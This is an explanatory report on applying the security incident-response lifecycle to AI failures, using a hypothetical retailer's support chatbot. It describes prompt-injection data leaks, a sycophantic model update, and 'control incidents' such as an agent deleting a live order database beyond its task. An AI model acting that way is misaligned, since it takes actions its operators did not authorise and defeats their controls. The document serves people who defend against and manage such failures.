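# Applying the cybersecurity incident response lifecycle to AI failures

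## The incident response lifecycle and the parts of an AI system

Incident response is the work an organisation does when something goes wrong with the security of its computer systems, such as an intrusion, a virus or a leak of customer records. Security teams organise this work as a lifecycle, an ordered set of activities to prepare for, handle and learn from incidents. The lifecycle was developed for servers, laptops and user accounts, but many organisations now also run services on AI models, which fail in different ways. *AI incident response plans*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, recommends keeping the traditional stages and revising them to cover those failures. How much revision they need depends on what each stage does in an ordinary security incident and on which parts of an AI system a responder can change.

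### Six phases, through one ordinary case

The SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, teaches a cycle of six phases: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack* (SANS Institute, 2017) describes this as a commonly accepted process. *Incident Handler's Handbook* (Kral, 2012) explains each phase for people who have to set up a response team.

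Suppose an accounts clerk types her password into a fake login page. That night a stranger uses it to log in and install malware (hostile software) on her workstation. The malware then copies itself to two file servers.

Preparation happened months earlier. Kral lists a written policy, a plan that ranks incidents by their effect on the organisation, a contact list, tools, regular drills and a way to give responders extra permissions at short notice. The most useful results for this firm are that somebody knows whom to call at night to disable an account, and that somebody kept disk images, which are complete copies of each machine's software made before the machine went into use. The responders also have some idea of what normal network activity looks like.

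Identification begins when the clerk tells the help desk that her computer is behaving strangely. Handlers collect log files, error messages and alerts, then decide whether the abnormal behavior is an incident and how far it extends. Kral recommends at least two handlers, one to assess the incident and one to help gather evidence. Here the logs show a login at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar address and the same malware on both servers. The handlers can now report that the incident affects one account and three machines.

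Containment starts from that scope, and Kral divides it into steps. The team first limits the damage by disabling the account and disconnecting the three machines from the network. It then takes a forensic image, an exact copy of each disk during the incident, because the next phase will destroy the evidence. Finally, it makes temporary repairs, such as deleting the intruder's hidden accounts and patching neighbouring machines, so that business can continue while staff build clean replacements. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the US government's 2012 guidance, warns that disconnecting a machine can cause further damage, because some malware contacts another machine at intervals and may encrypt or overwrite the whole disk if the contact fails.

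By the end of containment, the team has preserved its evidence and gained some time. During eradication, it wipes the three disks, reinstalls them from the original images, scans for anything left over, and closes the route the intruder used. After this phase, the team believes the machines are clean.

During recovery, staff carefully return the machines to service, check that they work, and watch for signs of reinfection. Kral has the system's owners or operators choose the date and time of the return, with advice from the response team. Staff then review the record of the whole incident at a lessons-learned meeting, which Kral recommends holding within two weeks and NIST within several days. Any changes they decide on, such as a second login step for the accounts department, become part of the firm's preparation for the next incident.

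### The same work in four phases

The 2012 guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-61 Revision 2, divides this work into only four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. It renames identification and lessons learned, and combines containment, eradication and recovery into one phase.

Merging containment, eradication and recovery is practical because a team may still be wiping the first server when it finds the malware on a fourth machine and has to return to detection. NIST describes this loop and adds that in some incidents eradication is unnecessary or happens during recovery. Separating the steps is still useful for AI, where different companies may be responsible for stopping a bad output and for removing whatever produced it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations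 for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) allows this separation, since it replaced Revision 2 with a new model but tells organisations to use whichever lifecycle suits them best.

### The parts a responder may have to touch

The clerk's firm had to deal with machines and accounts. An AI service has those and several other parts. For example, a hypothetical retailer runs a chatbot, the support assistant, on a model it rents over the internet from a provider, the company that makes or hosts the model. The retailer is the deployer, the company that builds a product on the model. The shoppers who rely on the chatbot are its downstream users.

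The retailer has added four things to the rented model:

- a fine-tune, which is the model after further training on a smaller dataset of the retailer's own;
- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's text;
- a retrieval store of 40,000 help documents, which the model can look up while answering;
- a refund tool, which pays customers back and has its own credential for the payment system.

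The support assistant handles 500,000 conversations in the period at issue.

The table shows who controls each part of such a system. The speeds are rough estimates for a service of this size when someone on duty has the authority to act.

| Part | What it is | Who controls it | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | The numbers a model learned in training, and saved versions of them | Provider; the retailer chooses among the versions on offer | About a day to return to a saved version; weeks or more to train a new one |
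| Fine-tune | The model after the retailer's extra training | Retailer picks the data and decides whether to use it; provider trains and hosts it | Minutes to switch off; days to retrain and test |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Retailer | Minutes to hours |
| Retrieval store | Help documents and the index for searching them | Retailer | Minutes for one document; hours for the whole index |
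| Memory | What the system keeps from earlier exchanges | Whoever hosts it, retailer or provider | Minutes to clear |
| Filters | Checks on the text going in and coming out | Provider and retailer, each with its own | Minutes for the retailer's; the provider's change when the provider acts |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as refunds | Retailer | Minutes to disable |
| Credentials | Keys that prove identity to another system | Retailer for the refund tool; provider issues the key for using the model | Minutes to revoke |

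OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows two of these speeds. The update made the model, then available in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt late that night, expecting this to remove much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults. OpenAI was both provider and deployer, so it needed nobody's permission for either step.

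The retailer is in a worse position because it can return to an earlier model only while the provider still serves one. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum about shutdowns in 2026, reproduces an email in which the company said it would shut down a set of older models in three to six months. OpenAI also told developers in May 2026 that their fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired the base models. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. If the support assistant ran on that platform, the retailer could still switch off a faulty fine-tune after that date but could not train a corrected one there.

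System prompts, by contrast, have moved from the provider to the deployer. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for the reusable prompts it stored for developers, and told them to move the text into their own application code. This gives the deployer full control of the prompt, but an emergency edit goes out only as fast as the deployer can release software, which might be slow for a retailer that freezes its code before Christmas.

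*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), pairs removing poisoned data from the retrieval store with rebuilding the embeddings, the numerical index the system uses to find relevant text. Many such indexes hold copies of the passages they point to, so an old entry can keep supplying a document after staff have deleted it. For memory, CoSAI suggests making forensic copies before resetting it and purging conversation histories, just as responders copy a disk before wiping it.

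Control over a part and responsibility for its failure do not always fall to the same company. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) sets the rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party, on the ground that responders otherwise lose time blaming one another. Its worked example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection, an attack in which crafted text overrides the model's instructions. The framework divides the accountability four ways:

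- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform that hosts the service answers for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another.
- The application developer answers for input checks and for limits on what data the chatbot can reach.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data and for having incident procedures at all.

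With the support assistant, the retailer is both application developer and deploying organisation, so half the list is its own.

CoSAI's division of responsibility fits fine-tunes less well. It makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for carrying it out, but elsewhere the same document leaves fine-tuning decisions to the customer. If the retailer trained its fine-tune on bad examples that the provider never looked at, it is hard to see why the provider should be accountable for the result. The retailer and the provider would have to settle this by contract before an incident. The division also depends on who hosts the model. If a retailer ran a model on rented servers, CoSAI's scheme would give it responsibility for nearly everything above the provider's infrastructure, including the choice of which checkpoints to keep.

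### What the ordinary case took for granted

The handlers in the clerk's case made three assumptions, and they had good reason for each.

They relied on a known good state. The firm had disk images from before the intrusion and could check them. NIST recommends keeping cryptographic hashes of critical files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. A provider can also hash a model checkpoint to confirm that nobody has tampered with it, but the hash doesn't show whether the model behaved well when it was saved. If the problem is a general weakness, such as susceptibility to prompt injection, there may never have been a version without it.

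They also assumed that they could remove the cause. Staff can delete a malware file or disable a login whose password was stolen. Some AI failures are just as simple to fix. If a help document has the wrong returns policy, staff can remove it from the document store, and the wrong answers should stop. OpenAI's flattering model was harder to fix. In its early assessment, OpenAI pointed to several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the flattery. There was no single item to delete, so the company went back to the older version.

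The third assumption was that the same input gives the same result. If a scan of the rebuilt workstation comes up clean, a second scan a minute later should too, so a single test is good evidence. CoSAI warns that an AI model will not generally produce exactly the same output even from the same input and system prompt, and it tells responders to preserve the raw output because they may not be able to reproduce it. This variability also makes repairs harder to test. Suppose the support assistant wrongly promises a refund in one of every 1,000 conversations, at random, or about 500 times in 500,000 conversations. A handler who tries a fix and then replays 100 conversations has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of seeing no wrong promises, even if the fix did nothing.

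## What counts as an AI incident

An organisation responds to an incident only after somebody decides that one has happened. If a retailer's AI support assistant wrongly promises 500 refunds, the security team might investigate or might just forward the complaints to customer service, depending largely on how the retailer's response plan defines an incident. A plan copied from ordinary security guidance may not cover these promises, because nobody broke into a system.

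### The definition in US law

In Revision 3, Nelson and colleagues define an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login or an application's answer to a request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence from any cause, including a power failure, but the guidance covers only adverse events related to cybersecurity. "Incident" is a narrower term, and the guidance takes its definition from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. An occurrence can meet that definition in either of two ways.

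Under the statute, one kind of incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity ..." of information or an information system. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. Because jeopardy is enough, an attacker who obtains an administrator's password at a software company has already caused an incident, even if no customer data has been taken.

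The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes ordinary work from the definition. A technician who takes a server offline for maintenance reduces its availability, but has permission to do so. Authority is usually easy to judge when the suspect is a stranger with a stolen password. It is harder to judge with an AI agent, which may have permission to use a tool but not to take a particular action with it.

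An occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or the organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. This criterion requires neither damage nor an attacker, and the organisation has some control over what it covers because it writes the policies. For example, if the retailer's security policy lets the support assistant pay refunds only against a valid order number, a refund without one is an incident, whether an attacker, a bad help document or chance caused it.

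That control has limits. A rule that the chatbot must describe delivery times correctly is hardly a security policy. Read literally, "violation of law" would cover a late tax return, so the guidance's restriction to cybersecurity events has to narrow the phrase. All seven example incidents in Revision 3 involve an attacker, so a security team that learned the definition from them would probably look for one.

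### Three other definitions

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, adapted the statute for its playbook on sharing information about AI threats. The adapted version, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), covers risks to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems the AI system enables or creates, and of the information stored on any of them. It keeps "without lawful authority" but drops the part about laws and policies, so the retailer could not widen it by writing a stricter policy.

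In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, bases its definition on the system's behavior instead. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event that arises from "undesirable or unexpected behavior of an AI system" and causes harm to people or property. The definition covers both immediate and potential harm, whether caused directly or indirectly, and whether or not anyone intended it.

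Brennen supports this breadth with a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents, about 95% of which involved no attacker. That figure is probably too high, because the incidents came from public media between 1988 and 2021. A company has good reason to keep quiet about the theft of its model, while people treated unfairly by an algorithm may go to a journalist. The sample also ends before most people had used a chatbot. Still, the true share of attacks would have to be many times higher than about 5% for a definition limited to attacks to cover most failures.

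The European Union's AI Act has a narrower term, the "serious incident". As *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* sets out, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
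- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the Act, many kinds of failure can count as serious incidents, but only if they lead to one of the four outcomes. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as possible incidents or malfunctions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this.

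The EU definition also has a different purpose, which is to determine when a company must report to a national authority. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that Article 73 places this duty on providers of high-risk systems, which would probably not include a shop's chatbot. Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. After a change in the law, the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for most listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that used the EU wording as its internal trigger would often not respond until someone had been hurt.

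### NIST's two categories

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to bring AI into the standards and methods that incident response teams use. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories.

In an AI cybersecurity incident, an adversary compromises the AI system. This working definition comes from CISA's playbook. Examples include prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without such a compromise. This category includes deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a bioweapon. It also includes malfunctions such as hallucination (stating invented facts), sycophancy (flattering users or encouraging their delusions) and reward hacking (meeting the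 literal goal through an unintended shortcut).

The plan was to begin with two workstreams, one for each category. The first would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI. The second would write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, especially where they affect national security or public safety. That emphasis makes sense for a government body, but the recommendations may offer little help to a retailer whose AI made 500 false refund promises.

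Neither workstream has yet produced a new version of the response guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, announced a report on the workshop and still listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it wrote "AI" in May.) A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy should help responders name attacks consistently, but it doesn't provide a response procedure.

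The closest thing to a result on malfunction is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The actions need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

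The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. They treat an action that results from an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so it cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. The document does not cover hallucination, flattery or most misuse. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

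### Five cases under each definition

The table below applies the wording of each definition to particular cases, where the differences matter most. Its answers are not official rulings. In the first row, a customer's crafted message makes the support assistant reveal another shopper's address. In the fourth, a developer gives an agent a valid credential to tidy up test data, and the agent deletes the live order database. In the fifth, a fraudster asks an unmodified model for persuasive emails to shoppers, and the model writes them.

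| Case | Revision 3 | CISA playbook | In-Q-Tel | EU serious incident | NIST category, May 2026 | Control incident, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection leaks data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a breach of data protection duties | Attack on AI | No, an attacker instructed it |
| Chatbot invents a refund policy | Only if it breaks a relevant law or policy | No | Yes | Unlikely | AI-induced: malfunction | No |
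| Model flatters users into bad decisions | Only if it breaks a relevant law or policy | No | Yes | Only if a listed harm follows, such as serious injury | AI-induced: malfunction | No |
| Authorised agent deletes a database | Yes if it broke a policy; otherwise depends on "lawful authority" | Doubtful | Yes | Only if the damage is serious enough | AI-induced: malfunction | Yes, if the deletion went beyond the task |
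| Fraudster uses a model as designed | For the provider, yes if its use policy forbids fraud | No | Unclear | Unlikely | AI-induced: misuse | No, the user instructed it |

Only the prompt injection is clearly a case for a security team. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update was recognisably incident response, but the update did not meet CISA's definition of an incident, which shows how much a security definition can leave out.

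Whether the first part of the statute covers the deleted database depends on what "authority" means. If it means permission to use the system, the agent had it, and the first part does not apply even though the shop can no longer take orders. If it means permission for the particular act, nobody gave it. The second reading fits ordinary practice better, since a security team would investigate an employee who used a valid password to wipe a database out of spite. But if the developer told the agent to "clean up the database" without saying which one, the deletion looks more like an operator's mistake.

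CISA's version adds another difficulty because the order database existed before the agent and is hard to describe as a system that the agent enabled or created. NIST's May categories also fit the case poorly. The attack category requires an adversary, and the outline of the AI-induced category excludes compromises of security properties such as availability. The case fits the AI-induced category comfortably only under its fuller working definition, which covers any malfunction that causes harm. The October definition of a control incident fits the case much better.

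Whether the fraudster's email counts as an incident depends on the organization. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, puts AI that deceives people on an attacker's behalf outside the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, argues in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that misuse becomes a security incident for the provider when its hosted model is not supposed to serve the request. The same email could therefore be an incident at one provider and normal business at another with looser rules. If the fraudster runs a downloaded model on his own computer, no provider can respond. A firm that receives the email has an incident once a clerk types her password into the fake page, and its responders can disable her account without knowing whether a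 person or a model wrote the message.

### One process or two

The argument for a single broad definition is that responders often don't know the cause of a failure when they start. Suppose the support assistant pays out 40 strange refunds overnight. The cause might be a message written to manipulate it, an incorrect help document or a random error, and in all three cases the sensible first step is to switch off the refund tool. If attacks and accidental failures had separate processes, someone would have to guess the cause before anyone could act.

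Practitioners at the workshop mostly wanted to keep the existing lifecycle. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services describes AI incident response as the same planning cycle with new assets, stakeholders and failure modes, rather than a new discipline. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity thinks the lifecycle still applies but that agents expose a specific weakness in each phase. He rejects both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that organisations should start again. For example, responders who would once have contained an incident by isolating part of a network now have to limit what an agent may do. Both men spoke in the session on attacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the lifecycle suits failures such as flattery or invented policies.

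A broad definition of an AI incident can cover almost anything. In-Q-Tel's wording counts every odd answer with some potential for harm as an incident, so a service with 500,000 conversations will produce a great many, and a team would need a separate threshold for declaring one. MIT's *Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, the workshop's keynote, lists AI risks that include unemployment, the devaluation of human creativity and the concentration of power, which an on-call engineer cannot contain. McGregor chose "incident" for his database because "accident" excludes intended harm and "vulnerability" does not describe an event. He now advises people to say which type they mean, such as an AI security incident or an AI misuse incident. The broad term works well for collecting reports, but a response team must know the type of incident before it can call the right people.

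Supporters of separate processes for attacks and malfunctions can point out that the later work differs. After an attack, responders look for the intruder's route and expect another attempt. After a malfunction, the company has to decide what the product should have done, which may require product staff, lawyers or, if a model has given health advice, doctors. Companies' incentives also differ. McGregor observes that companies already cooperate on security because it makes their products more secure, but that records of accidents and malfunctions can expose them to product liability claims. If one process handled both kinds of record, lawyers' caution about accidents could easily slow the sharing of information about attacks.

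However, a real incident can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA acknowledge that an agent in a control incident might break into another company's system, which would also be a cybersecurity incident. The classification also depends on the cause. The deletion of the order database was an attack if hidden text on a web page told the agent to do it, and a control incident if the agent did it unprompted. During the first hour, the retailer may know only that the database is gone, not what caused it.

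These objections apply at different times, which suggests a compromise. A deployer can use a broad definition to decide whom to call and what to switch off, then separate attacks from malfunctions once it has evidence of the cause. It can check the incident against the wording of each legal reporting duty. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns in his workshop abstract that people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable, and risk building mechanisms that suit none of them. For the 40 strange refunds, the same person would take the call whatever the cause, and the security team would take over if the logs contained a crafted message. The retailer would have to give the person taking the call authority over the refund tool and enough training to recognise both kinds of failure.

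## How NIST's 2025 incident response guidance maps onto AI

Once the retailer has decided who takes the first call about its support assistant, it needs a written plan for what happens next. NIST's SP 800-61 is an obvious starting point. The current version, Revision 3 of April 2025, replaces the four phases of the 2012 version with six functions from NIST's general framework for managing security risk. It lists AI among other risks, such as privacy and safety, that should inform decisions during an incident, but it gives no steps for dealing with a failed model.

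### Why NIST replaced the cycle

According to Nelson and colleagues, when NIST published Revision 2 in 2012, incidents were fairly rare, most had a narrow, well-defined scope, and response and recovery usually took a day or two. A separate team could deal with one incident, hold a review meeting and make improvements before the next. Incidents are now frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. A firm that waits until the end of a two-month recovery to make improvements may well have another incident before then.

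Nelson and colleagues give no figures for either period, and not all AI failures fit the newer description. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within about two days of recognising the problem but explained the cause later, so it was still learning from the incident after service was back to normal.

The new model has three levels. The bottom level is Govern, Identify and Protect, which replace the old preparation phase. These functions cover security work that a firm does all the time, such as setting policy, listing its equipment and limiting access. NIST does not count them as part of the response. The top level is Detect, Respond and Recover, which cover the incident from the first sign of trouble to restored service. The middle level is Improvement, a category within Identify, where staff collect lessons from every function and use them to adjust any of the functions.

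Suppose a handler finds a crafted message in the support assistant's logs at 9 a.m. Under a literal reading of the 2012 cycle, the people who maintain the filters would learn of it at a review meeting after service had resumed. Under Revision 3, the handler sends it to them that morning, while the refund tool is still off. NIST keeps the review meeting, especially for major incidents, as one of several sources of improvement.

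### Outcomes with little procedure

Revision 3 is a Community Profile, meaning it adapts NIST's 2024 Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 to a purpose that many organisations share. The framework is a list of outcomes, each with a code. For example, RS.MI-01 belongs to the Respond function and reads "Incidents are contained". Revision 3 rates an outcome as high priority if it is a core incident response activity for most organisations, medium if it directly supports the response, and low if it supports it indirectly. Many outcomes also have short recommendations or notes.

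For RS.MI-01, Nelson and colleagues recommend letting handlers choose containment actions manually. They also suggest automating some actions and authorising internet or cloud providers to take others. They do not explain how to isolate a machine, because NIST decided that response techniques change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for one fixed document to cover. NIST moved most of the document's links to a website it can update without issuing a new revision.

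Guidance written as outcomes suits AI fairly well. "Incidents are contained" is a sensible aim whether a handler disconnects a server or disables a refund tool. But the retailer still has to work out which part of the support assistant to switch off.

NIST gives every outcome under Detect, Respond and Recover a high priority, including monitoring who enters the building, so the ratings don't help a team decide which of these to do first. Only eight entries elsewhere are rated high, among them a response policy, exercises and backups. NIST encourages organisations to change the ratings, and the retailer has reason to reconsider two of them. Log records are rated medium, but the retailer may be unable to reproduce a bad answer that it didn't record. Backups are rated high, but the retailer can back up only its own parts of the system, such as the system prompt and the help documents, and not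 the weights of a rented model.

Organisations can still use another lifecycle, though NIST expects larger and more technology-dependent ones to benefit most from a model that emphasises continuous improvement. A small organisation could reasonably keep the six SANS phases as its plan and use NIST's outcomes as a checklist.

### A crosswalk for the support assistant

CoSAI's incident response framework has a table that matches each function to the closest SANS phase and lists some AI tasks for it. The version below keeps CoSAI's matches but uses tasks that the retailer could do. The last column shows how well each function fits. An outcome "carries over" if a security team could apply it as written, "needs new content" if the aim still makes sense but the team has to write new steps, and "strains" if it relies on an assumption that may be false for a model.

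| Function | Outcome | Nearest SANS phase | For the support assistant | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | The organisation sets its risk strategy, roles and policy | Preparation | Name who may switch off the refund tool; agree by contract what the provider must report | Carries over |
| Identify | It understands its current risks | Preparation | List the model version, fine-tune, system prompt, document store and tools | Needs new content |
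| Protect | It uses safeguards against those risks | Preparation | Limit what the refund tool can pay; filter text; keep logs and copies of the prompt and documents | Needs new content |
| Detect | It finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises | Identification | Watch for changed settings, odd tool use and wrong answers | Strains |
| Respond | It acts on a detected incident | Containment and eradication | Disable the tool, revoke its credential, find the cause, tell affected shoppers | Needs new content |
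| Recover | It restores what the incident affected | Recovery | Return to an earlier prompt, fine-tune or model and test it | Strains |
| Improvement (within Identify) | It finds improvements across all the functions | Lessons learned | Add the failure to the tests; correct the plan | Carries over |

The Govern function applies to AI because Nelson and colleagues expect outside companies to take part in incident response. They recommend contracts that specify who shares information, who may act for whom, and whether a provider may shut down a service at once to contain an incident. All of this applies to a company that sells access to a model. They also note that a service provider may spot an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. A model provider might see the same crafted message at 50 shops when each shop has seen it only once.

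CoSAI's matches are less exact than they look in a table. In Revision 3, Respond also includes checking reports, investigating the cause, estimating the incident's size and notifying people. Some of that work belongs to identification in the SANS cycle. A handler who is still counting the shoppers who received false refund promises could therefore be in identification under SANS but in Respond under NIST. Improvement matches lessons learned even less closely, because lessons learned is the last SANS phase, while Improvement is continuous.

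Many of CoSAI's tasks require an organisation to have its own model. CoSAI suggests encrypting checkpoints, retraining from trusted baselines, and using material from incidents in later training based on human feedback. The retailer cannot do any of this to the model it rents. Even a provider should be careful with the last suggestion, because a new training signal based on users' ratings may have contributed to OpenAI's flattering update. CoSAI also proposes watermarking to deter prompt injection, but a watermark is a hidden pattern that helps people recognise AI-generated material, and it seems unlikely to stop an attacker's message from working. For Detect, where the retailer probably needs the most advice, CoSAI recommends in its table only that organisations ensure proper monitoring and telemetry.

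CoSAI says it focuses on Revision 3's lifecycle, but it organises its own response plan into five phases, from preparation to post-incident activities. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also have five stages: Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. They merge Govern, Identify and Protect back into preparation, make reporting a separate stage, and list CSF codes beside individual practices. Both probably use stages because someone handling an incident needs to know what to do first, and functions are more useful for sorting outcomes.

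Those codes also give a rough test of how much of the framework applies to AI agents. Of the ten technical controls the agencies recommend for preparation, nine cite the CSF or Revision 3. The exception is to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope and limits of the task. Ordinary software doesn't interpret instructions as agents do, so perhaps no existing outcome fitted.

### NIST's draft profile for AI

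NIST has started to write some of the missing content. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the CSF outcomes one by one, with a table for each of the six functions. They consider each outcome from three angles: Secure (protecting an organisation's own AI systems), Defend (using AI for security work) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). The support assistant falls mainly under Secure.

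For Detect, the draft recommends logging and monitoring an AI system's network traffic separately, so that responders can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event. It calls for new monitoring of what AI systems do, because they can create data and run their own code. It suggests checking inputs for attacks and outputs for unusual behavior. It describes standard security practice as sufficient for activity that a person starts.

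The draft is less convincing on outside providers. It advises organisations to log requests and responses, but says that the methods of monitoring a provider remain the same and that AI raises no special considerations. However, the retailer's provider could update the rented model so that it answers questions about returns differently. Ordinary supplier checks would miss this change because it would involve no intrusion or interruption in service.

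On response and recovery, Megas and colleagues treat AI partly as a tool for responders. Under Defend, they suggest that it could lock down systems automatically, help staff follow a playbook consistently, and help decide which systems to restore first. They also propose switching automatically to a trusted model version if a defensive AI system fails. Under Protect, in the outcome on resilience (PR.IR-03), they warn that it may be difficult to create backup systems or recreate data after an AI system fails, and that building and deploying a resistant model may be hard if earlier versions have the same flaw.

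The draft profile covers only cybersecurity. It is not meant for failures such as the support assistant inventing a refund policy with no attacker involved, though the retailer could still use its advice on monitoring outputs.

The profile is also unfinished. NIST released it as a preliminary draft and took comments until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes a January meeting whose results were to inform the next draft. NIST posted the record of that report in August, so the profile was still some way from final then. Participants asked for consistent AI terms and examples of use. They also raised concerns about the profile's stability over time, which resembles NIST's own reason for leaving procedures out of Revision 3. NIST is separately developing more detailed sets of security controls for AI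 systems, including agents.

### Baselines for behavior

A baseline is a record of a system's approved or normal state. Under DE.CM-09, which covers monitoring hardware and software, Nelson and colleagues recommend watching configurations for deviations from security baselines. This works for much of the support assistant. The retailer can compare the live system prompt with the approved text, or the refund tool's permissions with the approved list, and any difference is worth investigating.

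It is harder to apply to the assistant's answers, which vary even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the assistant properly promises a refund in 5% of conversations, and a fault adds one wrong promise per 1,000 conversations. In 10,000 conversations, the expected number of promises rises from 500 to 510. Nobody would notice the increase, because chance typically moves the number by about 22 in either direction. Over all 500,000 conversations, the expected total rises from 25,000 to 25,500, and chance typically moves it by only about 154. The fault is now visible, but 500 shoppers have already received a wrong promise. In practice, the fault would be even harder to see because refunds also rise and fall with the season.

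The baseline may also be wrong. If the retailer recorded normal behavior after someone planted a false document in the retrieval store, answers based on that document would count as normal. A deliberate update causes the opposite problem, since it is supposed to change the model's behavior. An alarm for any change would go off at every release, and staff would soon ignore it.

Saul (2026), of Amazon Web Services, recommends that teams write down in advance how an AI system degrades, what drift (a gradual change in its behavior) looks like, and where a compromise could hide behind behavior that seems normal. The retailer can use this list to test for particular faults, such as a refund promise that contradicts the returns policy. In the example above, such a test could catch the first wrong promise, whereas the problem would show up in the overall refund rate only after many thousands of conversations.

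### Restored models and root causes

Revision 3 calls for staff to check backups before using them (RC.RP-03) and to check restored systems before returning them to production (RC.RP-05). For both checks, Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as a known malicious file. For a saved model, a clean result, like a matching hash, doesn't rule out a fault that was there all along.

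CoSAI recommends testing the model for robustness and bias, and comparing it with performance and fairness thresholds before full release. These tests are more useful than a file check alone, but they give a different kind of evidence. A file check shows whether a file matches its fingerprint, while a test produces an estimated failure rate that somebody has to judge as low enough or not. The existing outcome can include such tests, since Revision 3 also recommends verifying the "correctness and adequacy" of a restoration. The retailer could test its refund answers as part of that verification.

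NIST, NSA and CISA take another approach for highly capable agents, with a Recover stage whose only practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. This checks the controls around the agent instead of the agent itself, which makes sense when restarting the agent would bring back the same model.

Root causes are a more serious difficulty. Nelson and colleagues recommend finding an incident's "underlying or systemic root causes" and, under RC.RP-05, remediating them before production use. If a prompt injection led to the 40 strange refunds, the systemic cause is the model's susceptibility to such attacks, which the retailer cannot fix. The provider may not be able to fix that susceptibility either, because some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data, according to Megas and colleagues. If neither can fix it, a strict reading of RC.RP-05 would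 keep the support assistant out of service permanently.

A narrower reading would count only causes that the retailer can remove. Here the refund tool paid out without checking for a valid order number, and a developer can add that check. Under this reading, however, a company could fix only the easiest cause and declare the incident over. The same crafted message might later make the assistant reveal a shopper's address, which an order-number check would not prevent.

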